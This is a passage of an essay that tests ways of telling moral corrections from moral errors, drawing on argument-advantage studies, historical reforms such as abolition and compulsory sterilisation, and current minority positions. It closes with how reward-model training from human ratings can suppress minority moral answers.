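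Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that the evidence for this is too weak to justify changing one's mind either way. Kumar and Campbell rely on experiments in which people judge imaginary cases about killing one person to save five. Changing the order of the cases moved the average judgment by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That change is small compared with coming to believe that slavery is wrong, and it could be explained in other ways. Small changes could add up if people reasoned often and the effects lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed people over time to find out.

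The historical evidence has different gaps. Suppose a country's factual knowledge and its moral opinions improved in the same decades. To show that reasoning connected them, a historian would need evidence that:

- the same individuals changed in both respects;
- their factual beliefs changed first;
- nothing else, such as rising wealth or pressure to conform, caused both changes;
- they changed their moral opinions by reasoning and not, for example, through sympathy.

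Studies suggest that contact between groups reduces prejudice mostly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and that what people learn about the other group matters less.

Hardly any explanation of abolition would meet these demanding standards, which Rehren and Blunden also apply to Tam's "We"-reasons. They do not rule out that reasoning works indirectly, with a few people reasoning their way to a new view and others then adopting it because of law, fashion or respect for those few. This plausibly describes the British campaign. If so, the campaign's victory is weaker evidence that the reformers were right, because most converts would not have checked the argument.

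### Measuring argument advantage

Researchers at Stockholm's Institute for Futures Studies have tested whether arguments push opinion in a predictable direction. In their *moral argument theory*, they assume that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while those about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to moral conservatives. A position has an *argument advantage* if harm, fairness and liberty arguments support it more strongly than they support its opposite.

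A small advantage is enough to produce a trend. Suppose 1,000 liberals, evenly divided on an issue like the rest of the population, each hear an argument from one randomly chosen person. About 250 of them hold the disadvantaged position and hear an argument for the other side. If one in ten of these changes sides, the advantaged position gains 25 people. Another 250 hold the advantaged position and hear an argument against it. If only one in 25 of these changes sides, it loses ten, for a net gain of 15. Conservatives respond equally to both sides, so their overall split does not change at first, but they soon start hearing the advantaged position more often and shift toward it too.

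To measure the advantage, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, recruited 965 people in the United States and Greece. Participants gave their own opinion on an issue, then rated how well each of several general arguments, such as "we should not be cruel", could support their side and the opposite side. Ratings ran from 0 to 1, and the score is:

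*argument advantage = average rating of harm, fairness and liberty arguments for a position − their average rating for the opposite position*.

Americans and Greeks produced almost identical scores. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* likewise reports that people's own opinions, ideology and nationality made little difference to such ratings. For example, an opponent of same-sex marriage can recognise that its supporters appeal to fairness.

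In 2019 the group tested the theory on 44 years of American polling. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, the study covered 74 issues, and positions with better harm and fairness arguments gained support faster. Support for gay rights rose quickly, while opinion on euthanasia, where both sides have strong arguments of this kind, moved slowly. In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) describe the link between argument advantage and popularity among liberals as "extremely strong". As the theory predicts, they also found that more frequent political discussion went with more liberal opinions among liberals but made little difference among conservatives.

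Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) ran a harder test in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, publishing forecasts before the next American survey. The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68 percent of 60 opinions, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, but explained only 13 percent of the variation in how much opinions changed. Those figures rose to 76 and 39 percent when the researchers left out 14 questions related to George Floyd's murder and the attack on the Capitol, an analysis they had not planned in advance.

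The 2025 study compared argument advantage with changes in opinion on 33 issues across 94 societies. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. In the analyses that the researchers had registered in advance, the correlation was 0.87 for ten issues in one set of surveys and 0.54 for 15 issues in another. For all 33 issues it was 0.63, so argument advantage accounted for about 40 percent of the variation. These examples come from the full data:

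| Position | Argument advantage | Change per decade (log odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +0.64 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +0.36 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| Lying can be justified | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | +0.14 |

A change of +0.64 means the odds of someone holding the opinion nearly doubled in ten years. The theory failed badly on immigrants' rights. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration gave people practical worries that the measure does not include. The theory also predicted the wrong direction of change for beating children, which became more acceptable in these surveys despite the obvious argument about harm.

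The results are impressive for such a simple measure, but they cover a short period. The surveys began in the 1980s, about when harm-related language in books also began to rise (World Economic Forum, 2019). The theory also depends on the arguments on each issue staying the same, but participants rated them after most of the change had happened, and nobody asked people in 1981 which arguments favoured accepting homosexuality. Some of the 33 issues also overlap, since two concern homosexuality and several concern sex outside marriage.

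Wealth is a possible rival explanation. *Testing Moral Progress* argues that rising incomes explain changes in values much better than the idea that the world is slowly learning moral truth. Strimling and colleagues answer that their theory predicts which opinions will change faster than others, while theories about economic development have not. Even so, a match between argument scores and national trends does not show that arguments changed individuals' minds, which is the gap Rehren and Blunden identified.

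In an experiment reported in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues. The results supported the idea that arguments about harm and fairness can persuade both liberals and conservatives.

### Persuasive, successful or true

A high argument advantage might be evidence that a position persuades people, that it will win, or that it is right. The experiment provides evidence about persuasion, and the surveys provide evidence about winning. A position can persuade people without winning, as with immigrants' rights, where the better-rated arguments were on the losing side.

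Neither kind of study tests whether a position is right. Their findings would bear on that question if morality consisted mainly of preventing harm, treating people fairly and leaving them free. Many people would accept that assumption, but Pius XI would not have, and polling cannot settle the disagreement. Nor could a forecast of future opinion, even an accurate one used to train a language model. The hindsight problem also makes the link between these arguments and being right look stronger than it is. If harm and fairness arguments shaped present opinion, the reforms that people now judge right will tend to score well, whether or not those arguments lead to moral truth.

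The ratings also measure whether an argument seems to fit a position, not whether its factual premises are true or the person using it believes it. Reformers who learn that harm arguments work have a reason to look for them, and in a study described in PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance*, people debating women's control over their own bodies often used such arguments strategically.

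### Scoring eugenics in 1912

Eugenicists could argue that their policies would prevent harm. In his 1908 memoirs, Francis Galton proposed to replace natural selection with processes "more merciful and not less effective", so that fewer children would be born only to die young. Others spoke of sparing families misery. Opponents could also appeal to harm, because the state proposed to cut people open, and they had strong arguments from fairness and liberty. But many Catholics objected mainly that sterilisation broke God's law, and the measure gives such arguments no weight.

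Nobody collected ratings in 1912, so any score is a guess. The invented figures below show how much it could depend on whom a rater had in mind when judging a law for the compulsory sterilisation of inmates:

| Kind of argument | Thinking of future children: for | Thinking of future children: against | Thinking of the inmate: for | Thinking of the inmate: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
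| Fairness | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Liberty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

A rater who thought mostly of future children would have given the law a small advantage of 0.10, while one who thought of the inmate would have scored it at −0.60. The wording of the question would also have affected the score, since "preventing hereditary suffering" sounds much better than "operating on inmates against their will".

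The method partly guards against this by asking people to rate the arguments for the side they reject. A supporter of sterilisation who had followed the debates in Parliament would have known that Josiah Wedgwood opposed eugenic laws on grounds of liberty. But modern raters agree about issues they have heard argued from both sides for years, whereas in 1912 most people had heard a lot from eugenicists and almost nothing from anyone living in an institution.

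Later opinion does not show which score would have been correct. Support for sterilisation laws grew for about two decades after 1912 and eventually collapsed. A theory that holds the arguments fixed would predict movement in only one direction, so it would need outside events to explain both the rise and the fall. Support for Prohibition followed a similar course, although the arguments about drunken violence and personal liberty were much the same in 1933 as in 1919.

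## How well the markers separate the cases

Nobody can recover the argument ratings that people would have given in 1912, so argument advantage cannot help to sort the historical cases. Five other markers can. Each is a possible sign of error that a contemporary could have looked for:

- *lost protection*: the reform takes from one class of people a basic protection that everyone could have at once;
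- *force on beneficiaries*: it uses force on the bodies or families of people it claims to help, who have no say in it;
- *rejection*: most of those people oppose it;
- *borrowed science*: its supporters present a value judgment as a scientific finding;
- *silenced objectors*: the authorities punish people who object, or stop them from leaving.

| Reform | Lost protection | Force on beneficiaries | Rejection | Borrowed science | Silenced objectors |
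|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | absent | disputed: apprenticeship forced freed people to work | absent | absent | absent |
| Women's suffrage | absent | absent | disputed: women organised on both sides, and nobody took a fair count | absent | absent |
| Animal welfare laws | absent | absent | disputed: animals cannot say | absent | absent |
| Compulsory sterilisation | present | present | disputed: officials rarely asked | present | disputed: inmates could not leave, but outside critics spoke freely |
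| Soviet collectivisation | present | present | present | present | present |
| Prohibition | absent | absent | disputed: women campaigned on both sides | present | absent |

Every error has at least one marker clearly present, and no correction has any. This is weaker evidence for the markers than it looks, because their definitions were developed from these same cases. If "lost protection" or "force on beneficiaries" had been defined more loosely, abolition would have counted as an error. A fairer test would use cases that played no part in shaping the definitions.

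### Four more cases

In 1916 Congress tried to keep children under 14 out of factories and to limit the hours of those under 16. Roland Dagenhart, a North Carolina mill worker, sued to keep his two sons at work, and in 1918 the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. According to *Hammer v. Dagenhart 1918*, a spokesman for the cotton manufacturers had looked for a family to bring the case. Mellett (1923), in *Dagenhart Boys Got Coca Cola for Their Part*, found that the elder son, Reuben, weighed 105 pounds at age 20, had left school after the third grade, and wished the law had stood. The court overruled that decision in 1941.

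Many working children would have disagreed with him. In 1909 Helen Todd, a Chicago factory inspector, asked some 500 young workers whether they would choose school or the factory if their fathers had good jobs, and the vast majority chose the factory (answers reprinted in the Samuel Gompers Papers). They said that teachers hit them, other children called them names, and a factory paid. Todd (1913) added in *Why Children Work* that an immigrant child who felt stupid at school felt useful at work. Their answers were good evidence about the schools, but they make the rejection marker a false alarm here. The markers of force and lost protection are both disputed. The law restricted manufacturers, but it cost families wages, and Dagenhart's suit claimed that it took away his sons' constitutional rights.

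Britain's decriminalisation of homosexuality is easier to classify. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended legalising private sex between consenting men, and Parliament did so for England and Wales in 1967. History & Policy's *Wolfenden and beyond* (2007) traces the committee's reasoning to Mill's harm principle and notes that openly homosexual witnesses gave evidence. The reform removed a punishment and forced nobody, so the only marker in doubt is borrowed science. Hansard (1966) records Humphry Berkeley, who introduced a reform bill, telling the Commons that homosexuality seemed to be an "in-born" condition for which nobody was responsible. But the harm principle did not depend on that claim, since men who had chosen to be homosexual would have harmed nobody either.

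American Indian boarding schools are now widely considered a mistake. Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the best-known one, wanted to "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man". Yet much of his 1892 speech, *The Advantages of Mingling Indians with Whites*, sounds like a plea to widen the moral circle. Pratt quoted the Declaration of Independence and said an Indian child "is born blank, like all the rest of us". That claim was better science than Goddard's, so the marker of borrowed science is absent in Pratt's case.

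The other four markers are present. Soldiers did not take white parents' children away. Holliday's *Hopi Prisoners on the Rock* describes how most Hopi parents in Arizona refused to send their children to a distant school, and how soldiers took 104 children from one village in 1890. Four years later, troops arrested 19 Hopi men, partly over a land dispute, and the army held them on Alcatraz for most of 1895. Newland's *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (2024) confirms at least 973 deaths across the federal system.

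Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties in India in June 1975 and soon turned to mass sterilisation to slow population growth. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) gives 2.6 million operations in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77, nearly twice that year's target. It also reports 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. According to *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026), officials first offered radios or money, but when too few people volunteered, they withheld teachers' pay and demanded sterilisation certificates for ration cards. The paper finds no evidence that the campaign lowered fertility.

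Force, rejection and silenced objectors all appear in the Indian case. Lost protection is disputed because officials pressured any household with two or three children, but Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* says the drives fell disproportionately on poor people and lower castes. Borrowed science is also disputed. The article quotes the historian Ramachandra Guha, who wrote that "everyone acknowledged" the need to control population, but that agreement was not a claim that science required force.

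With these four, there are five corrections and five errors:

| Marker | Errors: present | Errors: disputed | Corrections: present | Corrections: disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost protection | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Force on beneficiaries | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rejection | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Borrowed science | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Silenced objectors | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The new cases are not fully independent of the earlier ones. Canada's residential schools had already supported the force marker, and India's campaign resembles the earlier sterilisation laws. Two of the four are also poor examples of reform against a consensus. Justice Holmes wrote in his Dagenhart dissent, quoted in ABA Journal's *June 3, 1918*, that civilised countries agreed about the evil of child labour "far more unanimously" than about drink. And by 1966, Berkeley said, two polls had found 63 percent of the British public in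 favour of changing the law on homosexuality, although most people still found it distasteful.

### From a marker to a probability

If we count child-labour laws as force on beneficiaries but leave out apprenticeship, which was only one part of abolition, the marker appears in four of five errors and one of five corrections. Using those shares directly would put too much trust in ten cases, and a marker that appeared in no corrections would seem to prove error. A standard remedy is to add two imaginary cases to each group, one with the marker and one without. The rates then become 5/7 for errors and 2/7 for corrections.

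If a new proposal lacks the marker, the same calculation as for the moral circle applies, using the shares of corrections and errors that lack it:

*new odds = old odds × (5/7 ÷ 2/7) = old odds × 2.5*.

If one in ten minority reform positions is a correction, a position without the marker has about a 22 percent chance of being one, compared with about 4 percent for a position with it. Even a marker that split all ten cases perfectly would raise the chance from 10 percent to only 40 percent.

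The estimate also depends on how the two disputed cases are classified. A proposal without the marker has an 18 percent chance of being a correction if apprenticeship also counts as force on beneficiaries, and a 25 percent chance if neither disputed case counts. The starting figure of 10 percent is invented, and nobody has a good way to replace it. Starting at 50 percent instead would give a 71 percent chance without the marker and a 29 percent chance with it.

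### How easily luck finds a marker

Now imagine a worthless marker, whose presence in each case is like the toss of a coin. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways. Two of these separate the groups perfectly, because a marker found in every correction and no error would look as useful as the reverse. Someone who tries *n* worthless markers, each with a chance *p* of doing well, has a chance of *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ* that at least one does. Setting this to one half gives the last column:

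| Cases sorted correctly | Chance for one worthless marker | Worthless markers needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 2 in 1,024 | about 355 |
| 9 or more | 22 in 1,024 | about 32 |
| 8 or more | 112 in 1,024 | about 6 |

Nobody is likely to try 355 markers, but the force marker sorts only eight cases correctly on the count used above. With six candidate markers, there is about an even chance that at least one would do that well by luck. People have proposed more than six, and each reworded definition adds another. If we count only markers that point in the direction their supporters predicted, the number needed rises from six to about 12, which is still small.

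There were reasons to use these markers before anyone counted the cases, and those reasons deserve more weight than the counts. For example, people usually know when a rule hurts them, whatever the pattern in the ten cases.

The silencing of objectors is the only marker that classifies all four added cases correctly, but random guessing would also do that one time in 16. The marker also describes a government more than a proposal. Adding the early Soviet family law to the list would produce the marker's first false alarm.

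### Famous cases and forgotten ones

All ten reforms are famous, and mistaken reforms mostly become famous because their supporters gain power and do harm. A mistaken reformer who only wrote pamphlets could not send police or jail objectors. The markers may therefore be better for identifying mistaken reformers who gained power than mistaken reformers in general.

In a hypothetical set of 100 mistaken reforms, ten gain power, and eight of those use force on the people they are supposed to help. Of the 90 that fail, 18 called for such force. The marker then appears in 26 percent of all the errors, compared with 80 percent of those that gained power. If it also appears in 20 percent of corrections, its absence multiplies the odds of a correction by less than 1.1, which is almost no help. Nobody has the real numbers, because hardly anyone keeps records of failed reformers.

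Sociologists have the same problem when they study protest. *Movement Emergence and Success* describes a study of 20 communities that faced risky development projects, where researchers had good reason to expect opposition. They counted 28 protests, 24 of them in a single community, and in almost a third of the communities people came to welcome the project. Someone who studied only places with visible protest would get a very distorted idea of how communities respond.

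A more representative sample helps but doesn't settle everything. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reviews William Gamson's study of which features went with success among 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. Gamson found that groups with a single demand and a centralised organisation did better. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data and found that national crises made a difference, while organisation and tactics did not. Another critic doubted that the 53 cases were independent, since one group's success could depend on another's. Gamson and Goldstone were studying whether groups won, which is much easier to establish than whether they were right.

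### Coders who know the ending

Anyone who fills in a table like these today knows how each case turned out. In an experiment described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), people who were told how an event had ended rated that ending as having been more likely than they otherwise would have, even when the reported ending was false. They also changed their minds about which details were relevant.

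Apprenticeship shows how this could affect the markers. People would probably mention it first if abolition were now considered a mistake, but it is easy to treat as a detail because abolition was right.

Removing names and outcomes from the descriptions would help only a little, because any educated coder would recognise the debate over slavery. A better test would take every reform bill introduced in one legislature in, say, 1910, have people code the texts for the markers, and only then look up what became of each proposal. This would also include the forgotten failures. The hindsight problem would remain, because judging which proposals were right would still depend on present opinion.

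### What is left of the five markers

Several of the markers also tend to appear together. Governments use force mainly on people who refuse, and a government that forces people has a reason to silence them. If the absence of each of five markers independently multiplied the odds that a proposal is a correction by 2.5, a proposal with none of them would go from a 10 percent chance of being a correction to 92 percent. That is far too high, because a harmless but pointless reform could also lack all five. If all five markers measured the same thing, the chance would rise only to 22 percent.

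Force and rejection therefore work best as one marker, which applies when a reform has to be forced on people who are supposed to benefit from it but reject it. This is the best supported of the candidate markers, and it is much more useful as a warning than as a recommendation. A proposal that fits it needs an unusually strong defence.

Reforms aimed at children are still hard to classify. Exempting reforms meant to protect children would clear the child-labour laws, but also the boarding schools. Counting parents' refusal would count against both, since Roland Dagenhart opposed the child-labour laws. An observer at the time could have noticed that most Hopi parents refused, while Dagenhart was one father, recruited by an industry that profited from his sons' work. But that distinction comes from these two cases, and it would need to work on others before anyone relied on it.

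The lost protection marker has no clear false alarm, but the cases it sorts shaped its definition more than they shaped any other marker's, so it deserves less confidence than its score suggests. The borrowed science marker is even weaker, because it missed the boarding schools and because opponents of abolition and suffrage also used borrowed science.

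## Minority moral positions held today

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that liberal Western societies are probably committing some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. If he is right, one of today's unpopular moral positions may correctly identify that wrong, although he allows that nobody may have thought of it yet.

Williams first argues by induction. Nearly every past society had large moral blind spots. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while keeping slaves and crucifying people. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. He expects that the first generation to get everything right will have parents who got nearly everything right.

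One objection is that most of those societies punished critics and kept the people they harmed out of politics. A country with a free press and universal suffrage should find its mistakes sooner. This is a reason to lower the estimate, but perhaps not by much, since Sweden had both and still pressed people into sterilisation. A commenter on *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a blog post about Williams, objects that our descendants may condemn us without having the one true frame of reference. Williams is writing for moral realists, who would agree that later opinion doesn't make anything wrong. He does count past errors by present standards, but if those standards are badly mistaken, we are making the kind of error he suspects.

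His other argument is arithmetical. Suppose someone is 95 percent confident that legal abortion is no catastrophe, equally confident about the American prison system, and so on for 15 independent practices. The chance that all 15 are acceptable is

*0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46*,

so at least one is more likely than not to be a catastrophe. The weak point is the word "independent". If the 15 doubts stood or fell together, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only 5 percent. If no two could be true at once, it would be 75 percent. Williams thinks his figure is too low, partly because many possible errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. But others overlap, and anyone can lengthen the list by splitting an item in two.

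Williams wants societies to speed up intellectual progress and to keep their laws easy to change, for instance by letting laws expire unless legislators renew them. He would also consider giving up some privacy for social research and focusing schools on the most talented children. He concedes that societies might one day need to reverse such extreme measures.

### Farm animals and fetuses

The best-known case against animal farming is Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), which applies his principle of equal consideration to farms and laboratories. Tom Regan argued in 1983 that any animal with experiences and a life of its own has rights, however much people benefit from using it. Williams calculates that if a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and killing is wrong in proportion to consciousness, then killing the hundred million pigs Americans slaughter each year is as wrong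 as killing a million people.

In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, published in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 48 percent thought eating meat was permissible in ordinary circumstances, 26 percent favoured vegetarianism and 18 percent favoured veganism. These answers concern diet, and a ban on animal farming is a stronger demand. Only about one American in twenty is vegetarian or vegan, and Denver's voters rejected a slaughterhouse ban in 2024 by nearly two to one.

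A ban on animal farming would widen the moral circle. A supporter could argue that it takes no basic protection from any class of people, since everyone would lose the same freedom to farm animals. An opponent might point to herders in dry country where few crops grow, who would lose their living to a rule that richer people had made. Supporters who say that meat is also unhealthy should ask, as Cobbe's readers could have, whether their case would still hold if it turned out to be good for people.

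In 1989, Don Marquis gave the standard secular argument against abortion. He held that killing an adult is wrong mainly because it takes away the victim's future. Most fetuses, he argued, have a future like ours, so killing them is wrong for the same reason. Critics answer that a future can't belong to a being that has never had a mind to connect the two.

In a PhilPeople survey, 13 percent of philosophers thought first-trimester abortion impermissible. *Survey bioethicists views on bioethical issues* reports that 87 percent of 824 American bioethicists thought abortion permissible. About four in ten Americans call it morally wrong. Moral opposition to abortion is therefore a minority position among both experts and the public, but a much smaller one among experts.

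Marquis's supporters would say that legal abortion denies fetuses the protection from being killed that everyone else has. Their opponents would say that a ban takes control over their own bodies from pregnant women and from nobody else. Asking whether everyone could hold the protection at once doesn't help, because the two protections conflict in an unwanted pregnancy. Whether the force marker applies depends on what campaigners claim. If they defend a ban only for the sake of the fetus, it coerces women to prevent harm to another. If they also say that it protects women from a choice they would regret, it uses force on the bodies of the women it is supposed to benefit, many of whom reject it. Both sides also use science to support a moral claim when they treat a date from embryology as settling when killing becomes wrong.

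### Borders, prisons and births

In *Aliens and Citizens* (1987), Joseph Carens argued for largely open borders. He compared citizenship in a rich country to feudal privilege, because people inherit it and it greatly improves their chances in life. Few voters agree. In 2025 about a quarter of Americans told Gallup that they wanted more immigration, a far weaker position than support for open borders.

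Open borders would end the use of force to stop people from settling in another country, which roughly one adult in six would like to do, according to Gallup's worldwide polls. The polls are good evidence of what these people want for themselves, but someone who wants to move to Canada may not want every border open. Michael Walzer defended border control in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), arguing that a community that cannot choose its members cannot keep its character. Every country could have control of its borders, just as every person could have freedom to move, so each side can describe what it defends as a protection open to all. Some economists estimate that free migration could double the world's output. If they are right, that is a strong reason to open borders, but an economic estimate cannot by itself settle what citizens owe to strangers.

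Angela Davis's *Are Prisons Obsolete?* (2003) is the most widely read case for abolishing prisons. She wants to replace them gradually with better schools, health care, drug treatment and forms of justice that repair harm. Pollsters seldom ask about abolishing prisons. They more often ask about abolishing the police, which 15 percent of Americans supported in 2020.

Abolitionists point to the force that prisons use and to prisoners' own accounts of it. Victims of violence are also affected, and opponents expect poor neighbourhoods to lose the most protection if nobody can lock up dangerous people. Who claims to speak for a group again matters. In 2020 about four-fifths of Black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as before, and most also wanted major changes in policing. Williams calculates that at least 1.5 million American prisoners would be free if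 the country's incarceration rate were as low as Britain's, Canada's or Mexico's. This supports imprisoning fewer people, but Davis needs a further argument for abolishing prisons.

Antinatalists believe that having children is wrong. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar bases this view on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. A person who is never born avoids every pain and misses nothing, so he concludes that being born is always a harm. Critics reject the asymmetry and ask how an absence can be good if there is nobody for whom it is good. Surveys rarely cover antinatalism, and low birth rates don't show how common it is, since most people without children don't think parents wrong their children by having them.

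Most people say they are glad to be alive, which seems to count heavily against Benatar. He replies that people overrate their lives, and cites psychological research on optimism and on how people get used to misfortune. This research doesn't treat disagreement with him as proof of error, so it is better evidence than Cartwright's diagnosis of runaways. Still, it would have to show that nearly everyone is wrong about their own life. Benatar relies on persuasion. A government that enforced his conclusion would be using force on people's bodies and families, and a reader could object to that without refuting his asymmetry argument.

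### Selecting embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have a clinic test several embryos and choose which to implant. Some clinics test for a single disease gene. Others combine the small effects of many genes into a score for a trait such as height or intelligence. Julian Savulescu argued in *Procreative Beneficence* (2001) that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. He thought it was justified to persuade parents to do this, but not to coerce them.

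The bioethicists' support for embryo selection depended heavily on the trait. In *Survey bioethicists views on bioethical issues*, 82 percent accepted selection against somewhat painful medical conditions, but only 22 percent accepted it for non-medical traits like eye colour or height. Among philosophers, 64 percent thought human genetic engineering permissible, though that means changing genes rather than choosing among embryos.

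Defenders of embryo selection say that the old eugenics was wrong because the state coerced people, relied on bad science and put the population before the individual. Nicholas Agar's *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) accepts the word "eugenics" and argues that parents' freedom to choose makes the liberal kind morally different from the old. Defenders add that selection harms no child, because a different embryo would have become a different person.

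Michael Sandel replies in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) that coercion was not the only thing wrong with eugenics. He thinks parents who design their children lose the ability to accept them as gifts, and that this damages the relationship even when the design works. Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, objected that selection against disability lets one trait stand for a whole person. Savulescu answers that preventing a disability, like treating one, expresses no contempt for people who have it.

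Removing state coercion answers some objections to eugenics but not others. Pennypacker and Wiest objected to operating on unwilling people, and private selection meets that objection as long as nobody makes it a condition of insurance or care. Raymond Pearl's doubts about prediction have to be judged on new evidence. Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the top-scoring embryo would add only about 2.5 IQ points. More accurate scores would raise that figure, but they would not show that a cleverer child is a better one to have. Pius XI's objection still applies in full, and it is stronger for anyone who gives embryos moral standing, because clinics discard the embryos that parents reject. Private selection also still involves ranking people by heredity, though parents now do it for their own families.

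The markers were also absent from most of the milder, voluntary eugenics, so their absence from private selection is almost no evidence about whether Sandel is right.

### Moral standing for AI systems

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) for extending some moral consideration to a vast number of beings, including insects and eventually AI systems. In Examining Ethics' interview *Jeff Sebo* (2025), he says that people should ask whether a being might matter instead of whether it does, and give its interests at least a little weight if the chance is realistic and not negligible. WellBeing International puts his threshold at roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance. In Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), Sebo says the probability that current AI systems matter may be low but is not zero, and that waiting for broad agreement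 could let risky practices become hard to change.

Sebo says that farmers already kill over a trillion insects a year. If each counted for a thousandth of a being that certainly matters, together they would count as much as a billion such beings. Sebo admits that his reasoning may lead to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, in which enough barely worthwhile lives outweigh a smaller number of very good ones. UTS's *Should we widen our moral circle?* (2025) quotes him as saying that he set out to include insects and future AI systems and then felt "compelled to add microbes, current AI systems, and many other beings".

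Pope Leo XIV took the opposing view on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists at the Vatican that "machines are tools, not persons". According to Perfil's *León XIV alertó sobre el poder de los agentes de IA* (2026), his reason was that AI systems do not experience anything, have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* quotes his warning that giving them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave injured people facing "a faceless entity".

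Leo's claim about experience contradicts Sebo, who thinks nobody can be that sure. But Leo's warning about responsibility is compatible with much of what Sebo wants. Companies are legal persons even though they feel nothing, and Parliament protected cattle in 1822 without making them legal persons. A law could therefore forbid cruelty to an AI system and still hold its maker liable for the damage the system did.

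In 2020 only 3 percent of the philosophers PhilPeople surveyed accepted or leaned toward the view that some current AI systems were conscious, while 39 percent thought some future systems would be and 27 percent thought they would not. The public was less sceptical. By 2023 one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* found that 38 percent favoured limited rights for advanced AI, 8 percent favoured eventual human-like rights and 34 percent favoured none, but it covers only 353 people, who are not typical of the public.

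Sebo's supporters would see granting moral standing to AI as an extension of moral concern, like the one for animals. Leo's supporters would compare it to honouring the Roman gods, who he thinks never existed. An AI's own testimony can't settle the disagreement, because a developer can train a language model to say that it has feelings or that it doesn't. Owners also have a motive to believe whichever answer benefits them. A company that sells AI labour gains if its systems have no moral standing, while one that has caused an accident might gain if the system could take the blame.

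### Beneficiaries who cannot object

The best-supported marker applies when supporters of a reform have to force it on beneficiaries who reject it. In most of these disputes the supposed beneficiaries cannot reject anything:

| Position | Supposed beneficiaries | Can they object? | Who might face force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending animal farming | farm animals | no | farmers, herders, people who eat meat |
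| Banning abortion | fetuses; for some supporters, women too | fetuses no, women yes | pregnant women, doctors |
| Open borders | migrants | yes | residents who want limits |
| Abolishing prisons | prisoners and their neighbourhoods | yes | few people directly |
| Antinatalism | people who would otherwise be born | no | nobody, unless a state enforces it |
| Selecting embryos | future children | no | nobody, unless embryos count |
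| Standing for AI systems | AI systems | disputed | developers and users |

This may be partly a result of earlier reforms. Adults who can speak and vote are now better able to make themselves heard, so more of the remaining disputes concern beings who depend on others to speak for them.

The markers can still help identify which questions to examine. One question about a ban on animal farming is what herders say about it. For embryo selection, a question is whether parents can refuse without penalty, and for AI standing, it is who would pay when a system harms someone. The answers can also change as a proposal changes. An antinatalist who writes a book and one who drafts a sterilisation bill may share every premise, but the bill needs a far stronger defence.

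## Whether a training signal could tell corrections from errors

People now ask language models about animal farming, abortion and embryo selection. The answers depend partly on the *training signal*, the scores or labels used in training to make a model give some answers more often than others. The usual signal, people's ratings, cannot distinguish a correction from an error. A signal that could do so might help people find the moral mistakes that Evan Williams thinks we are making.

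### From ratings to a reward

Developers show a *rater* two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that fits the raters' choices. The standard formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It implies that

*score of A − score of B = ln(share of raters who prefer A ÷ share who prefer B)*.

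If 5 percent of raters prefer an answer that condemns some practice, the gap between its score and its rival's is ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95), which puts it about 2.9 lower. The gap is the same whether the 5 percent are abolitionists or cranks, because the formula doesn't include their reasons. Hiring more raters would only make the 5 percent estimate more precise.

The next stage of training can make the minority answer rarer still. Developers push the model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. In theory, a model that began by giving the two answers equally often ends up giving them in the ratio

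*minority answers ÷ majority answers = e^(−2.9 ÷ strength of the penalty)*.

With a penalty of 1, the minority answer still appears 5 percent of the time. With a penalty of 0.5 it appears about once in 360 answers, and with 0.1 practically never. The model can therefore give the majority answer almost every time, even when raters split 95–5.

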